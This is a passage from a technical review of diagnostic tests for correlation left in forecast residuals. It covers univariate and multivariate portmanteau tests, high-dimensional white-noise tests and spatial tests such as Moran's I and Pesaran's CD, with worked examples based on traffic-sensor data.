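McLeod (1978) showed that a portmanteau test can use the seasonal lags alone. In a correctly specified seasonal model with period S, the residual autocorrelations at lags S, 2S and so on up to mS behave like those at lags 1 to m in a non-seasonal model. The Ljung-Box formula therefore applies to the seasonal lags, with the number of seasonal coefficients subtracted from the degrees of freedom.

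A test of seasonal lags alone can mislead, however, if the model leaves correlation at short lags. Grigoletto and Lisi simulated series of 500 steps with a period of 4 and fitted models that had the right seasonal part but no short-term part. The residuals had strong correlation at lag 1 and essentially none at the seasonal lags, yet the seasonal Ljung-Box test, at a nominal 5%, rejected between 13% and 32% of the time. This happens because chance autocorrelations are larger in a series that is already correlated. In one simulated case, the true lag-1 correlation is 0.4, which multiplies the variance of the estimates at longer lags by 1 + 2 × 0.4² = 1.32, so a threshold computed for white noise is too low. The residuals are not white, so the rejection is correct, but an analyst who took it as evidence of a missing seasonal effect would repair the wrong part of the model.

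Grigoletto and Lisi therefore combine short and seasonal lags, for one or several seasonal periods, in a single Ljung-Box sum. They prove that this sum still approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of lags minus the number of fitted coefficients. In their simulations, with periods of 4 and 7 and five lags for each component, the joint test rejected correct models close to 5% of the time for series of 250 steps or more. When the fitted model omitted an autoregressive term with a coefficient of 0.1, the test detected this 17% of the time with 250 steps, 30% with 500 and 55% with 1,000. When the coefficient was 0.3, the detection rate was at least 92%.

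They then applied it to hourly traffic counts from one sensor on Madrid's M-40 ring road, from 3 February to 29 March 2024. Their model has five coefficients and covers short-term, daily and weekly patterns. They tested 18 lags: the first eight hours, five daily lags and five weekly ones. The statistic was 16.42 with 13 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.227, so the test did not reject the model. This result is weaker support for the model than it looks, because they chose the model partly by examining the residual autocorrelations of the same data.

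### Several series at once

Running a Ljung-Box test on every series separately leaves out lagged cross-correlation. To include it, the analyst estimates the whole autocovariance matrix at each lag from the vectors $e_t$, which hold the residuals of all d series at step t:

$$\hat\Gamma(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=h+1}^{n} e_t\,e_{t-h}^{\top}.$$

Chitturi (1974) worked with vector autoregressions, which forecast each series from the past of all of them. Hosking (1980) and Li and McLeod (1981) worked with vector ARMA models, which also use past errors. All three pooled every entry of these matrices up to lag m:

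$$Q_m = n\sum_{h=1}^{m}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\hat\Gamma(h)^{\top}\,\hat\Gamma(0)^{-1}\,\hat\Gamma(h)\,\hat\Gamma(0)^{-1}\right),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one series this is the Box-Pierce statistic. The three papers define the correlation matrix of the residuals differently, but Mahdi and McLeod (2016), in *Improved Multivariate Portmanteau Test*, point out that the resulting statistics are equal. The papers do differ in how they correct for short records. Hosking replaced the factor n with n²/(n − h) inside the sum, much as Ljung and Box had done, while Li and McLeod added d²m(m + 1)/(2n). In simulations the two corrections work about equally well.

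The usual threshold comes from a chi-square distribution with d²(m − p − q) degrees of freedom, where d is the number of series, m is the number of lags tested, and p + q is the number of fitted coefficient matrices. Each lag adds d² degrees of freedom, one per correlation, and each fitted matrix removes d². For example, a vector autoregression that uses one past step of two series, tested over five lags, has 4 × (5 − 1) = 16 degrees of freedom. With hundreds of series, each lag can add hundreds of thousands of correlations, and the chi-square approximation becomes inaccurate.

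Because of the two inverses of $\hat\Gamma(0)$ in the formula, same-time correlation between the residuals can't cause a rejection, however strong it is. To see this, let L be a matrix with $LL^{\top} = \hat\Gamma(0)^{-1}$ and form the standardised residuals $z_t = L^{\top}e_t$. In the sample, these have variance 1 and exactly zero same-time correlation. $Q_m$ is n times the sum of the squares of all their correlations at lags 1 to m.

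This is the right null hypothesis for one-step forecasts under squared error, because even the best forecaster can leave same-time correlation. However, the test does not detect same-time correlation that a better model would have removed.

Düker, Matteson and colleagues (2024), in *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models*, note that Hosking later derived his statistic as a Lagrange multiplier test. Such a test measures how steeply the fit would start to improve if the analyst added terms to the model, here more lags, and it does not require fitting the larger model. The statistic is therefore large when past residuals would improve a linear forecast.

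### Two series that pass separately and fail together

Take two series of residuals over 400 time steps, each with variance 1. Their same-time correlation is 0.6. Neither has any correlation with its own past, but B's residual has a correlation of 0.1 with A's residual one step earlier:

$$\hat\Gamma(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Gamma(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

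At lag 1, the Ljung-Box statistic is zero for both series. For Hosking's test, the diagonal entries of $\hat\Gamma(0)^{-1}$ are 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.5625, and because $\hat\Gamma(1)$ has only one non-zero entry, the trace is 0.1² × 1.5625² = 0.0244. The statistic is

$$\frac{400^2}{399}\times 0.0244 \approx 9.79 .$$

The threshold with 4 degrees of freedom is 9.49, so the test rejects, with a p-value of 0.044.

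Without the same-time correlation, the same lagged cross-correlation would have given a statistic of only 4.01, well below the threshold. The difference comes from the standardisation. A's last residual alone explains 1% of B's variance, but the last residuals of A and B together explain 1.56%, even though B's own last residual explains nothing by itself. B's current residual also shares a part with A's current residual, and the standardised test measures the lagged correlation against the variance that remains after removing that part. So same-time correlation can make a lagged correlation easier to detect, although it can't cause a rejection by itself.

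The choice of lags matters more here than with one series, because each extra lag adds four correlations instead of one. Testing five lags instead of one would add about 16 to the statistic if the residuals were uncorrelated at the other four lags. The total would be roughly 25.8, below the threshold of 31.4 for 20 degrees of freedom.

### A determinant instead of a sum

Mahdi and McLeod extended a test that Peña and Rodríguez had devised for a single series in 2002. They take the correlation matrices of the standardised residuals, $\hat R(h) = L^{\top}\hat\Gamma(h)L$, and arrange them in one large matrix with identity matrices along the diagonal:

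$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_m=\begin{pmatrix} I & \hat R(1) & \cdots & \hat R(m)\\ \hat R(1)^{\top} & I & \cdots & \hat R(m-1)\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots\\ \hat R(m)^{\top} & \hat R(m-1)^{\top} & \cdots & I\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathfrak D_m = -n\log\left|\hat{\mathfrak R}_m\right| .$$

If every lagged correlation is zero, the determinant is 1 and the statistic is 0. Otherwise the determinant is smaller and the statistic positive. The determinant also factors into

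$$\left|\hat{\mathfrak R}_m\right| = \prod_{h=1}^{m}\left(1-\hat\eta_h^2\right),$$

where $\hat\eta_h^2$ is the proportion of the residuals' generalised variance (the determinant of their covariance matrix) that a linear forecast from the previous h residual vectors would remove. A large statistic thus means that the residuals are predictable from their own past.

For small correlations, the statistic is close to a weighted version of Hosking's sum, with weight m on lag 1, m − 1 on lag 2 and so on down to 1 on lag m. With only one lag, the weight is 1, so the two statistics are nearly equal. In the example with two series, this statistic is 9.89 and Hosking's is 9.79.

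Mahdi and McLeod found that, without this standardisation, the test is useless when the series are correlated with each other at the same time. If the matrix contained ordinary correlations, two serially white residual series with a same-time correlation of 0.6 would give a determinant of about 0.64⁶, or 0.07, at five lags, instead of 1.

The chi-square approximation for this statistic is poor unless the record is very long, so Mahdi and McLeod get the p-value by simulation. They generate 1,000 artificial data sets from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and compute the statistic from each new set of residuals. The p-value is the proportion of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one, with 1 added to the numerator and denominator. For correct models of two series with 100 to 500 steps, tests at a nominal 5% level rejected between 2.5% and 9.5% of the time with the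 approximation, and between 3.7% and 6.5% with simulation.

They then compared power on eight textbook models, fitting a one-lag vector autoregression to data that came from something more complicated. The p-values came from simulation for both tests, so the comparison was not distorted by bad thresholds. Some of the results, for 100 time steps, were

| True model | Lags tested | Determinant test | Hosking's test |
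|---|---|---|---|
| Two series, autoregression with two lags | 5 | 68% | 53% |
| Two series, autoregression with two lags | 30 | 30% | 23% |
| Two series, moving average with one lag | 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Two series, moving average with one lag | 30 | 95% | 44% |
| Three series, vector ARMA | 5 | 96% | 85% |
| Three series, vector ARMA | 30 | 55% | 33% |

Hosking's test did better than the determinant test only in a few cases with 50 time steps and 20 or 30 lags. But the true models all had at most two autoregressive lags and one moving-average lag, so most of the correlation left in the residuals was at short lags, which the determinant test weights most heavily. The simulations don't show how well the determinant test would do on a forecaster that had missed only a daily cycle.

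How the p-value is computed can change a test's conclusion. Mahdi and McLeod fitted a three-lag vector autoregression to 996 monthly returns on IBM shares and the S&P 500 index. They tested five lags with the determinant statistic and got a p-value of 10.4% from the chi-square approximation and 1.7% from simulation. They warn that the simulated value is probably too small, because the volatility of returns changes over time. *Diagnostic Checking in Multivariate ARMA Models With Dependent Errors Using Normalized Residual Autocorrelations* (2024) develops tests for errors that are uncorrelated but not independent, as such returns may be.

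Simulation also works when no degrees of freedom remain, as Mahdi (2020) notes in *portes*, a guide to a software package for these tests. The drawback is that simulation refits the model in every round. On an ordinary processor, 1,000 rounds took 102 seconds for a vector autoregression on four series of 1,000 steps. For a neural network that takes an hour to train, they would take about six weeks.

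### What is wrong with the usual threshold

Most users of Hosking's statistic still take the threshold from the chi-square distribution with d²(m − p − q) degrees of freedom. Hallin and Liu (2022), in *Center-outward Rank- and Sign-based VARMA Portmanteau Tests*, show that the usual justification is wrong. If the number of lags m stays fixed while the record length n grows, the statistic does not converge to this distribution, even for normally distributed noise, contrary to Hosking's theorem. Letting m grow with the square root of n, as Hosking advised, doesn't make the theorem correct, because the degrees of freedom would then grow without limit too. Chitturi, and Li and McLeod, had claimed only that the distribution is approximately chi-square when both m and n are large. Taniguchi and Amano had found the same problem for a single series in 2010.

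The one-coefficient autoregression from earlier shows how large the error is. When its residuals are tested over m lags, the limiting distribution of the Ljung-Box statistic is that of

$$\chi^2_{m-1} + \varphi^{2m}\,\chi^2_1 ,$$

where the two chi-square variables are independent. Fitting the coefficient doesn't remove a whole degree of freedom. It leaves behind a fraction $\varphi^{2m}$ of one. With φ = 0.5 and three lags the fraction is 1/64, and a nominal 5% test rejects 5.0% of the time. With φ = 0.9 it is 0.53, and the test rejects 7.2% of the time. With φ = 0.9 and 20 lags it is 0.015, and the rate is back to 5.0%.

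Similarly, Hallin and Liu's corrected result shows that, with enough lags and a long enough record, Hosking's statistic is as close as one likes to another statistic that has the stated chi-square distribution in the limit. The number of lags needed depends on how quickly the effect of a shock dies out in the model. In their simulations with two series and 1,000 time steps, five lags were enough for Hosking's test to reject at close to its nominal rate. The usual threshold is therefore often adequate in practice, but it is least reliable when a model with a long memory is tested over a few lags.

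For a fixed number of lags m, *Diagnostic Checking for Wasserstein Autoregression* instead estimates the covariance matrix of the residual autocorrelations and uses it to standardise them. This accounts for the fitted parameters directly and keeps all m degrees of freedom, but the matrix must be invertible. In the autoregression above, one of its eigenvalues is $\varphi^{2m}$, which shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the method suits short lag lists, where the usual rule is worst.

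### Ranks instead of values

Hallin and Liu's second objection to Hosking's test is that a few extreme residuals can dominate it. In one simulation, they added shocks of size 20 to four consecutive time steps out of 1,000, two upward and then two downward, in noise with a standard deviation of 1. Those four steps contribute about 1,600 of the 2,600 total sum of squares in each series. Even if the model's coefficients were exactly right, the shocks would produce a lag-2 autocorrelation of about −0.3. Hosking's test rejected the correct model at least 97% of the time. The rejection was in a sense correct, because the four shocks do form a pattern, but a road closure or a faulty sensor could produce the same pattern without the forecaster being at fault. In another simulation, 30 heavy-tailed steps at the start of an otherwise normal record of 1,030 steps raised the test's rejection rate to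 about 80%.

With a single series, statisticians deal with this by replacing each residual with its rank, so that the largest counts the same whether it is 3 or 300. Vectors have no natural order, so Hallin and Liu's test constructs one. It lays out a grid of n points in a ball, for instance 25 distances from the centre in each of 40 directions, and matches each residual vector to its own grid point in the way that minimises the total squared distance. The grid point's distance from the centre serves as the residual's rank, and its direction as the residual's sign. The test then computes lagged covariances from the ranks and signs, and pools them over lags as Hosking's test does. Every assignment of grid points to time steps is equally likely for the true innovations, whatever the distribution of the noise, but only approximately so for the residuals of a fitted model.

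The most successful version, which they name after van der Waerden, rescales the ranks to the distances that normally distributed vectors would have. It kept close to its nominal size in both simulations with extreme values. They also compared power when the true model included one more past error than the fitted one, using for each test the number of lags that had turned out best:

| Noise | Van der Waerden test | Hosking's test |
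|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27% | 20% |
| Mixture of three normals | 66% | 35% |
| Skewed and heavy-tailed | 58% | 24% |

The advantage under normal noise is uncertain because the figures come from 300 simulated series, but the other two advantages are too large to be chance. One version of the test, which used only the signs and not the ranks, rejected correct models too often under the mixture noise at every number of lags tried, from 5 to 25.

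The rank-based test also requires the analyst to estimate the model's coefficients with a matching rank-based estimator. With the usual Gaussian estimates, the argument that gives the test's threshold no longer applies. Hallin and Liu derived that argument for vector ARMA models, so an analyst can't simply apply it to the residuals of a neural network trained on squared error.

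## What changes when there are hundreds of series?

The number of lagged correlations grows with the square of the number of series. A widely used set of Los Angeles traffic data has 207 sensors, which gives 207² = 42,849 correlations at each lag. A test of 12 lags, or one hour of five-minute readings, pools 514,188 of them. For white residuals, Hosking's statistic should average 514,188, and the 5% threshold is about 1,670 higher. In a record of 2,000 steps, a correlation of r adds roughly 2,000r² to the statistic, so a single lagged correlation would have to be about 0.91 to raise the statistic from its average to the threshold.

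Hosking's test also needs the inverse of $\hat\Gamma(0)$, here a 207 × 207 matrix. This inverse does not exist when there are fewer time steps than series.

### Why the usual threshold fails

Even when the inverse exists, the chi-square threshold can be far too high. In *On testing for high-dimensional white noise*, Li, Lam, Yao and Yao simulated white noise with 50 series and 100 time steps. The Hosking and Li-McLeod tests, which differ only in how they correct for short records, rejected whiteness about 0.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. As the ratio of series to time steps rose from 0.1 to 0.5, rejection rates fell towards zero. The test statistics had the right average but varied much less than the chi-square distribution implies.

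Hosking's test can never reject when there are exactly as many time steps as series. Standardising the residuals then forces all the columns of the table to be at right angles to one another, and all the rows too, whatever the data. As a result, the statistic always equals the mean of the chi-square distribution, which is d² per lag for d series. With half as many series as steps, the statistic varies, but its standard deviation is only about half that of the chi-square distribution. The threshold is then more than three standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.6.

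A test that almost never rejects white noise also misses real correlation. Li, Lam and colleagues found that both tests lost power when each series repeated a tenth of its previous value, most severely when the ratio was above 0.5. Both regained reasonable power when the researchers replaced the chi-square threshold with the 95th percentile from simulated white noise, so much of the loss came from the threshold.

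The bias is clear once the ratio of series to time steps exceeds about 0.1. For 207 series, that means records shorter than 2,070 steps, which is about a week of five-minute readings or nearly six years of daily ones.

### Adding up the correlations or taking the largest

Two kinds of test avoid the inverse of $\hat\Gamma(0)$. A sum-type test adds up the squares of all the lagged covariances. With m lags, the statistic of Li, Lam and colleagues is

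$$G_m=\sum_{h=1}^{m}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\hat\Gamma(h)^{\top}\hat\Gamma(h)\right)=\sum_{h=1}^{m}\sum_{i,j}\hat\Gamma(h)_{ij}^2 .$$

$G_m$ is also the sum of the squared singular values of the matrices, which measure how much each matrix stretches a vector in its main directions. In white noise of n steps, $G_m$ averages about $m[\operatorname{tr}\Gamma(0)]^2/n$ by chance. The test subtracts an estimate of that average and compares the remainder with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2m}\,\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma(0)^2)/n$. Same-time correlation increases this standard deviation, which raises the threshold. Series with large errors dominate the statistic because it uses covariances, so an analyst whose series differ greatly in scale would want to rescale them first.

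A max-type test uses only the largest correlation. Chang, Yao and Zhou (2016), in *Testing for high-dimensional white noise using maximum cross correlations*, define

$$T_{\max}=\sqrt{n}\;\max_{1\le h\le m}\;\max_{i,j}\,\left|r_{ij}(h)\right| ,$$

where $r_{ij}(h)$ is the correlation between series i now and series j h steps earlier. In white noise, the estimated correlations are approximately jointly normal. The authors estimate how they vary together, draw 2,000 random normal vectors with the same covariances, and record the largest absolute entry of each. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold. For 207 series and 12 lags, the covariance matrix would have 514,188 rows, but the method never has to build it. Each draw instead multiplies the products of residuals at each time step by random weights and adds them up, which takes only about n random numbers.

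A simpler threshold comes from *Testing for high-dimensional white noise*, in which Feng, Liu and Ma derive the distribution of the maximum for large d and n. At the 5% level, their test rejects when

$$T_{\max}^2 > 2\log(md^2)-\log\log(md^2)+4.80 .$$

With the 207 sensors, 2,000 time steps, one lag and no same-time correlation, this formula means the max-type test rejects if any of the 42,849 correlations exceeds about 0.109 in absolute value. The sum-type test multiplies each squared correlation by 2,000 and adds up the results. If the residuals are white, this sum averages about 42,849, with a standard deviation of 293.

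Suppose that one sensor's residual has a correlation of 0.15 with another's at the previous step, and that nothing else is correlated. This adds 45 to the sum, or 0.15 standard deviations. Now suppose instead that every sensor has a correlation of 0.02 with the previous residuals of six others. None of these 1,242 correlations is likely to reach 0.109, but together they add 994, or 3.4 standard deviations. The approximate power of each test is

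| Correlation at lag 1 | Sum-type test | Max-type test |
|---|---|---|
| One correlation of 0.15 | 7% | 97% |
| 1,242 correlations of 0.02 | 96% | 9% |

Using the single correlation would cut one sensor's error variance by 2.25%, while using the 1,242 weak ones would cut every sensor's by about 0.24%.

Published simulations show the same pattern. When Chang, Yao and Zhou gave only 12 of 150 series any correlation over time, their test kept substantial power with 300 time steps, while the portmanteau tests had none. The sum-type test was more powerful when Li, Lam and colleagues made all 20 series depend on their own past.

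### Combining the two

An analyst rarely knows beforehand whether a forecaster has left a few strong correlations or many weak ones. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the rate of false positives. Feng, Liu and Ma prove that, for white noise with many series and a long record, the two statistics are nearly independent. They can therefore use Fisher's method for combining p-values:

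$$T_{FC}=-2\log p_{\max}-2\log p_{\text{sum}} .$$

For white noise, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, so the test rejects at the 5% level when it exceeds 9.49. Two p-values of 0.06, neither significant alone, give 11.25 and a rejection. But if one p-value is 0.5, the other has to be below about 0.017, rather than 0.05, for the test to reject.

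The simulations used 200 steps and 60 or 90 series, with the dependence confined to a block of one to ten series. The max-type test generally failed when the dependence was spread out, and the sum-type tests failed when it was confined to very few series. Combining the two types of test gave the highest power in most cases. The combined test was somewhat conservative because the max-type test with the formula above rejected white noise only about 1% of the time.

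They also tested the residuals of a standard three-factor model of share returns over sliding windows. For weekly returns on 381 companies, with two lags and 70-week windows, the combination rejected whiteness in 98% of windows, the max-type test in 89% and the sum-type test in 58%. For monthly returns on 374 companies, with 60-month windows, the combination rejected in 49%, the max-type test in 0% and the sum-type test in 70%. The true correlation in these returns is unknown, so a higher rate does not prove that a test is better. But the monthly figures show how a component that never rejects can weaken the combination.

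### A sum-type test with a safer threshold

As the first section showed, the sum-type test of Li, Lam and colleagues rejects white noise too often when all series tend to have large errors at the same moments. Writing the sum of squares in terms of the residual vectors $e_t$ shows the cause:

$$\sum_{i,j}\hat\Gamma(h)_{ij}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t,s}\left(e_t^{\top}e_s\right)\left(e_{t-h}^{\top}e_{s-h}\right).$$

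Each term compares two time points, t and s. It is large and positive if the residuals at t and s resemble each other and the residuals h steps earlier do too. When t and s are the same, the term depends only on the overall size of the residuals, not their direction. If that size varies a lot, these terms vary more than the threshold allows for.

Feng, Liu and Ma leave these terms out. *An Adaptive L2-type Test for High-dimensional White Noise* (Chang, He and colleagues, 2026) does too, and also replaces the normal threshold. Its statistic follows a weighted sum of chi-square variables when the number of series is fixed, and becomes normal when the number grows. A single data set cannot show which description fits better, so the paper uses a method that works for both. The method multiplies all the residuals at each time step by +1 or −1, chosen at random, and recomputes the statistic without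 retraining the forecaster. Giving all the residuals at a time step the same sign change breaks up correlation over time but leaves $\hat\Gamma(0)$ unchanged. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the statistic over 1,000 rounds.

The authors simulated between 5 and 40,000 series. With two lags, the new test rejected white noise between 4.5% and 5.8% of the time, while the test of Li, Lam and colleagues reached 40%. With 200 series and 200 steps, the rejection rates included

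| Simulated residuals | Adaptive test | Li, Lam and colleagues | Fisher combination | Max-type, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, with large errors in all series at the same moments | 5% | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Same noise, plus 0.07 of each series' previous shock | 75% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Each series repeats 0.1 of its last value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Scattered, stronger links within and between series | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

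The 45% rejection rate in the second row means little, because the same test rejected 30% of the time when there was no correlation. The third row also shows an advantage of having many series. With only 5 series of the same kind and length, the adaptive test detected the correlation 27% of the time.

The usual weakness of max-type tests against many small correlations only partly explains the zeros in the last column. In the fourth row, some true correlations were above 0.5, and the formula of Feng, Liu and Ma would put the threshold at about 0.35, so the bootstrapped threshold must have been much too high. It can also be too low. With 14 series and 200 steps, the same test rejected one kind of white noise 15% of the time. Chang, Yao and Zhou had found the test only mildly conservative in most of their simulations, which used 300 steps and at most 150 series. Their results improved when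 they first applied a linear transformation that concentrates the correlation within individual series. For independent normal noise with 150 series, this brought the rejection rate to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

Chang, He and colleagues did not simulate a case with one strong correlation among hundreds of otherwise white series. Their test statistic is still a sum, so the test would have little power in the first toy case above.

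### Comparing whole time steps

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, compute no correlations. Their test measures how similar the residuals at two time steps are, across all series at once, and checks whether steps close together in time are more alike than steps far apart. The statistic is

$$Z=\sum_{t\neq s}\left(\frac{1}{1+(t-s)^2}-1\right)S(e_t,e_s),\qquad S(e_t,e_s)=-\sum_i\left|e_{i,t}-e_{i,s}\right| .$$

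The weight is −0.5 for adjacent steps and approaches −1 for distant ones, so the analyst does not have to choose a number of lags. If the steps are independent and identically distributed, every ordering of them is equally likely. Exact formulas give the average and variance of Z over all orderings, so the test does not require reshuffling the steps. With 50 or 100 steps and 200 to 800 series, the test rejected independent noise between 3.7% and 6.3% of the time, even when the noise had extremely heavy tails.

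The test also detected dependence without correlation, which the rival tests mostly missed. One example, from the first section, was the product of three successive normal draws. Past values help predict the size of this product but not its average. Such a rejection would matter to someone who needs prediction intervals, but it would not show that a point forecaster judged by squared error could do better.

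### What each test assumes

All five tests allow same-time correlation, as Hosking's does. They differ in what they require over time.

| Test | Condition over time | Condition on same-time correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Lam and colleagues, sum-type | independent | no shared shock may dominate |
| Chang, Yao and Zhou, max-type | uncorrelated, with dependence that fades | none |
| Feng, Liu and Ma, combination | independent | few strongly correlated pairs, no dominant shock |
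| Zhu and colleagues, similarity | independent and identically distributed | none |
| Chang, He and colleagues, adaptive | independent and identically distributed | no shared shock may dominate if there are many series |

The independence conditions are sometimes stricter than necessary. When Chang, He and colleagues simulated uncorrelated noise whose volatility depended on its past, their test still rejected between 4.4% and 5.8% of the time. A dominant shared shock, such as rain over a whole city, need not distort a test much either. If one shock caused nearly all the variance, a one-lag sum-type test with a normal threshold would reject white noise about 7% of the time.

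Chang, Yao and Zhou prove that their threshold remains valid for the residuals of a fitted model if the estimated parameters converge and the forecasts change smoothly with them. The theory behind the other four thresholds does not account for fitting, so those tests are safer on data that was not used to fit the forecaster.

None of the five tests uses information about which series are neighbours. Zhu and colleagues applied their test to daily counts of check-ins by mobile users in Tokyo, on a 20 by 20 grid of cells. The test rejected independence, with p-values of 0.0001 for May to July and 0.0008 for August to October. The data were raw counts, so a weekly cycle could have been enough to cause the rejections. The similarity measure compares each cell only with itself on another day, so shuffling the cells around the map would have given the same p-values.

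With hundreds of sensors, ignoring where they are on the road can make a test much less sensitive. In the toy case with 1,242 weak correlations, suppose each sensor's six partners were its known neighbours on the road. A sum over those pairs alone would lie about 20 standard deviations above its average for white noise, instead of 3.4.

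## How is correlation between series or places tested?

The tests in the last two sections look for correlation over time and allow the residuals of different series to be correlated at the same step. Geographers and economists have long tested for this same-time correlation. Geographers usually have a map and compare neighbours, while economists, whose series are often countries or firms, may have no map and so compare every pair. Even the best forecaster can leave same-time correlation, so a rejection by one of these tests does not by itself mean the forecaster is flawed. To find correlation that a forecast could have used, the analyst also has to compare neighbours across time steps.

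### Weight matrices and Moran's I

To use a map, an analyst first encodes it as a spatial weight matrix W, which has one row and one column for each of the N series. The entry $w_{ij}$ sets how much series j counts as a neighbour of series i. The simplest choice is 1 for adjacent places and 0 for all others, including the place itself. Weights can also shrink with distance, which need not be physical. For countries, Pesaran (2004), in *General Diagnostic Tests for Cross Section Dependence in Panels*, mentions trade patterns as an alternative.

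Moran's I, which dates from around 1950, measures whether neighbours have similar values. For the residuals $e_i$ at one time step, with average $\bar e$, it is

$$I=\frac{N}{S_0}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(e_i-\bar e)(e_j-\bar e)}{\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2},\qquad S_0=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}.$$

For example, five places in a line might have residuals 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, with a weight of 1 between adjacent places. The products across the four links are 2, 0, 0 and 2. The formula counts each link in both directions, so the sum in the numerator is 8, and $S_0$ is also 8. The squared residuals add up to 10, so I = (5/8) × (8/10) = 0.5.

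Without any spatial pattern, the expected value is −1/(N − 1), here −0.25. It is negative because the deviations from the average add up to zero, so if one place has a positive deviation, the other four deviations must add up to a negative number.

To judge whether 0.5 is unusually high, the analyst can shuffle the residuals among the places and recompute I. Five different values have 120 orderings. Eight of these give 0.5 and none gives more, so the p-value for positive correlation is 8/120, or 0.067. With five places, even the smoothest pattern is not significant at the 5% level. Larger maps have too many orderings to list, so analysts draw a random sample. Anselin's textbook chapter *Moran's I* uses 999 random orderings to judge a value of 0.6011 for incomes across Chicago's community areas. The number of orderings sampled limits how small the p-value can be, and with 999 the minimum is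 0.001.

Subtracting the average across places means Moran's I cannot detect a shock that affects every place equally. If the five residuals were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, Moran's I would still be 0.5. A forecaster's residuals should average zero over time, so an analyst could leave out the subtraction. Moran's I would then be 0.91, because the shared shock would count as similarity between neighbours.

### The same residuals with other neighbours

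The result also depends on the weights. Many analysts divide each row of W by its sum, so that every place gives its neighbours a total weight of 1. Under the simpler scheme, places with many neighbours count for more. For the residuals 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2,

| Neighbours and weights | Moran's I |
|---|---|
| Adjacent places, equal weight for every link | 0.50 |
| Adjacent places, each row adding up to 1 | 0.60 |
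| Places two steps apart, equal weight for every link | −0.17 |

The expected value is −0.25 in all three cases, so the last choice of neighbours would leave almost no sign of a pattern. All three choices are valid, but each measures similarity along different links, and failing to reject does not rule out correlation along links with zero weight. The analyst should therefore fix the weights before looking at the residuals, as with the number of lags.

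### Residuals from a fitted regression

Shuffling assumes that every ordering of the residuals is equally likely, which is false for residuals from a regression on the same data. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every input, and if the inputs vary smoothly across the map, this makes neighbouring residuals less alike. An encyclopedia article from the University Consortium for Geographic Information Science (UCGIS) credits Cliff and Ord with working out the distribution of Moran's I for such residuals.

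For a regression with k coefficients and independent normal errors of equal variance, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[I]=-\frac{N}{S_0}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}WX\right]}{N-k},$$

where X holds the inputs. With only an intercept, this is −1/(N − 1) again. If the regression on the five places also includes a straight-line trend along the road, the expected value falls to −0.5. A result of −0.25, which would look like no correlation under the usual rule, is then well above what independent errors would give on average. The variance changes too.

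The correction uses the matrix X of a linear regression, so it does not apply to a neural network. Testing the errors on new data avoids this problem.

### Local Moran's I

A single number for the whole map can hide a problem in one district, especially if neighbours are alike in one area and opposite in another. In 1995 Anselin split Moran's I into one value per place,

$$I_i=\frac{(e_i-\bar e)\sum_j w_{ij}(e_j-\bar e)}{\frac1N\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2},$$

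which add up to $S_0$ times the global value. For the five residuals they are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first two places have high values because the forecasts there and next door were too low, and the last two because the forecasts were too high. The analyst therefore has to look at the signs of the residuals as well. Testing every place separately also brings back the problem of many tests: with 207 sensors, about ten would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Zambon and Alippi, whose own local scores build on this approach, note that such methods rarely allow for missing data or series with different distributions.

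### Comparing every pair

Without a map, an analyst can compute the same-time correlation $r_{ij}$ between the residuals of every two series over T time steps. There are N(N − 1)/2 such pairs, or 21,321 for 207 sensors. The two best-known tests pool them in different ways. The Lagrange multiplier (LM) test of Breusch and Pagan (1980) adds up their squares, and Pesaran's CD test, short for cross-section dependence, adds up the correlations themselves:

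$$LM=T\sum_{i<j}r_{ij}^2,\qquad CD=\sqrt{\frac{2T}{N(N-1)}}\sum_{i<j}r_{ij}.$$

If the series are independent, LM approximately follows a chi-square distribution with N(N − 1)/2 degrees of freedom when N is small and T is large. CD approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects at the 5% level when the absolute value of CD exceeds 1.96.

The LM test rejects too often when there are many series and few steps. Its threshold is based on $T r_{ij}^2$ averaging 1, but for residuals from regressions on an intercept alone, with normal errors, the average is T/(T − 1). With 20 steps, that is 5% too high. The excess is negligible for one pair, but with 100 series it adds up over 4,950 pairs and raises the average LM statistic about 2.6 standard deviations above its intended value. CD does not have this bias because it uses the correlations without squaring them, and they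 average zero whenever the errors are symmetric. In a simulation by Pesaran with 1,000 series and five steps, the LM test rejected every time, with or without real correlation. The CD test rejected 5.5% of the time when the series were independent and 99% of the time when a weak common shock linked them.

The CD test is very sensitive when the correlations between series all have the same sign. With 207 sensors and 2,000 steps, it rejects if the average correlation exceeds 0.0003. A rejection on a data set this large is therefore little evidence of how strong the correlation is.

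Both tests also assume that the residuals have no serial correlation. If the series are independent of each other but each has an autocorrelation of 0.5 at lag 1, 0.25 at lag 2 and so on, the sample correlations between them have 1.67 times the usual variance. A CD test at the 5% level then wrongly rejects about 13% of the time. It therefore makes sense to test for serial correlation first.

### When positive and negative correlations cancel

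Because CD adds correlations without squaring them, those of opposite sign cancel. Suppose that three sensors are on a main road and a fourth is on a parallel street. An accident on the main road slows traffic at the first three, and the street empties or fills in the opposite way. Let every two main-road sensors have a correlation of 0.5, and let each have a correlation of −0.5 with the fourth sensor. The six correlations are

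$$0.5+0.5+0.5-0.5-0.5-0.5=0,$$

so CD is zero however long the record is. After 100 steps, LM is 100 × 6 × 0.25 = 150, against a threshold of 12.6.

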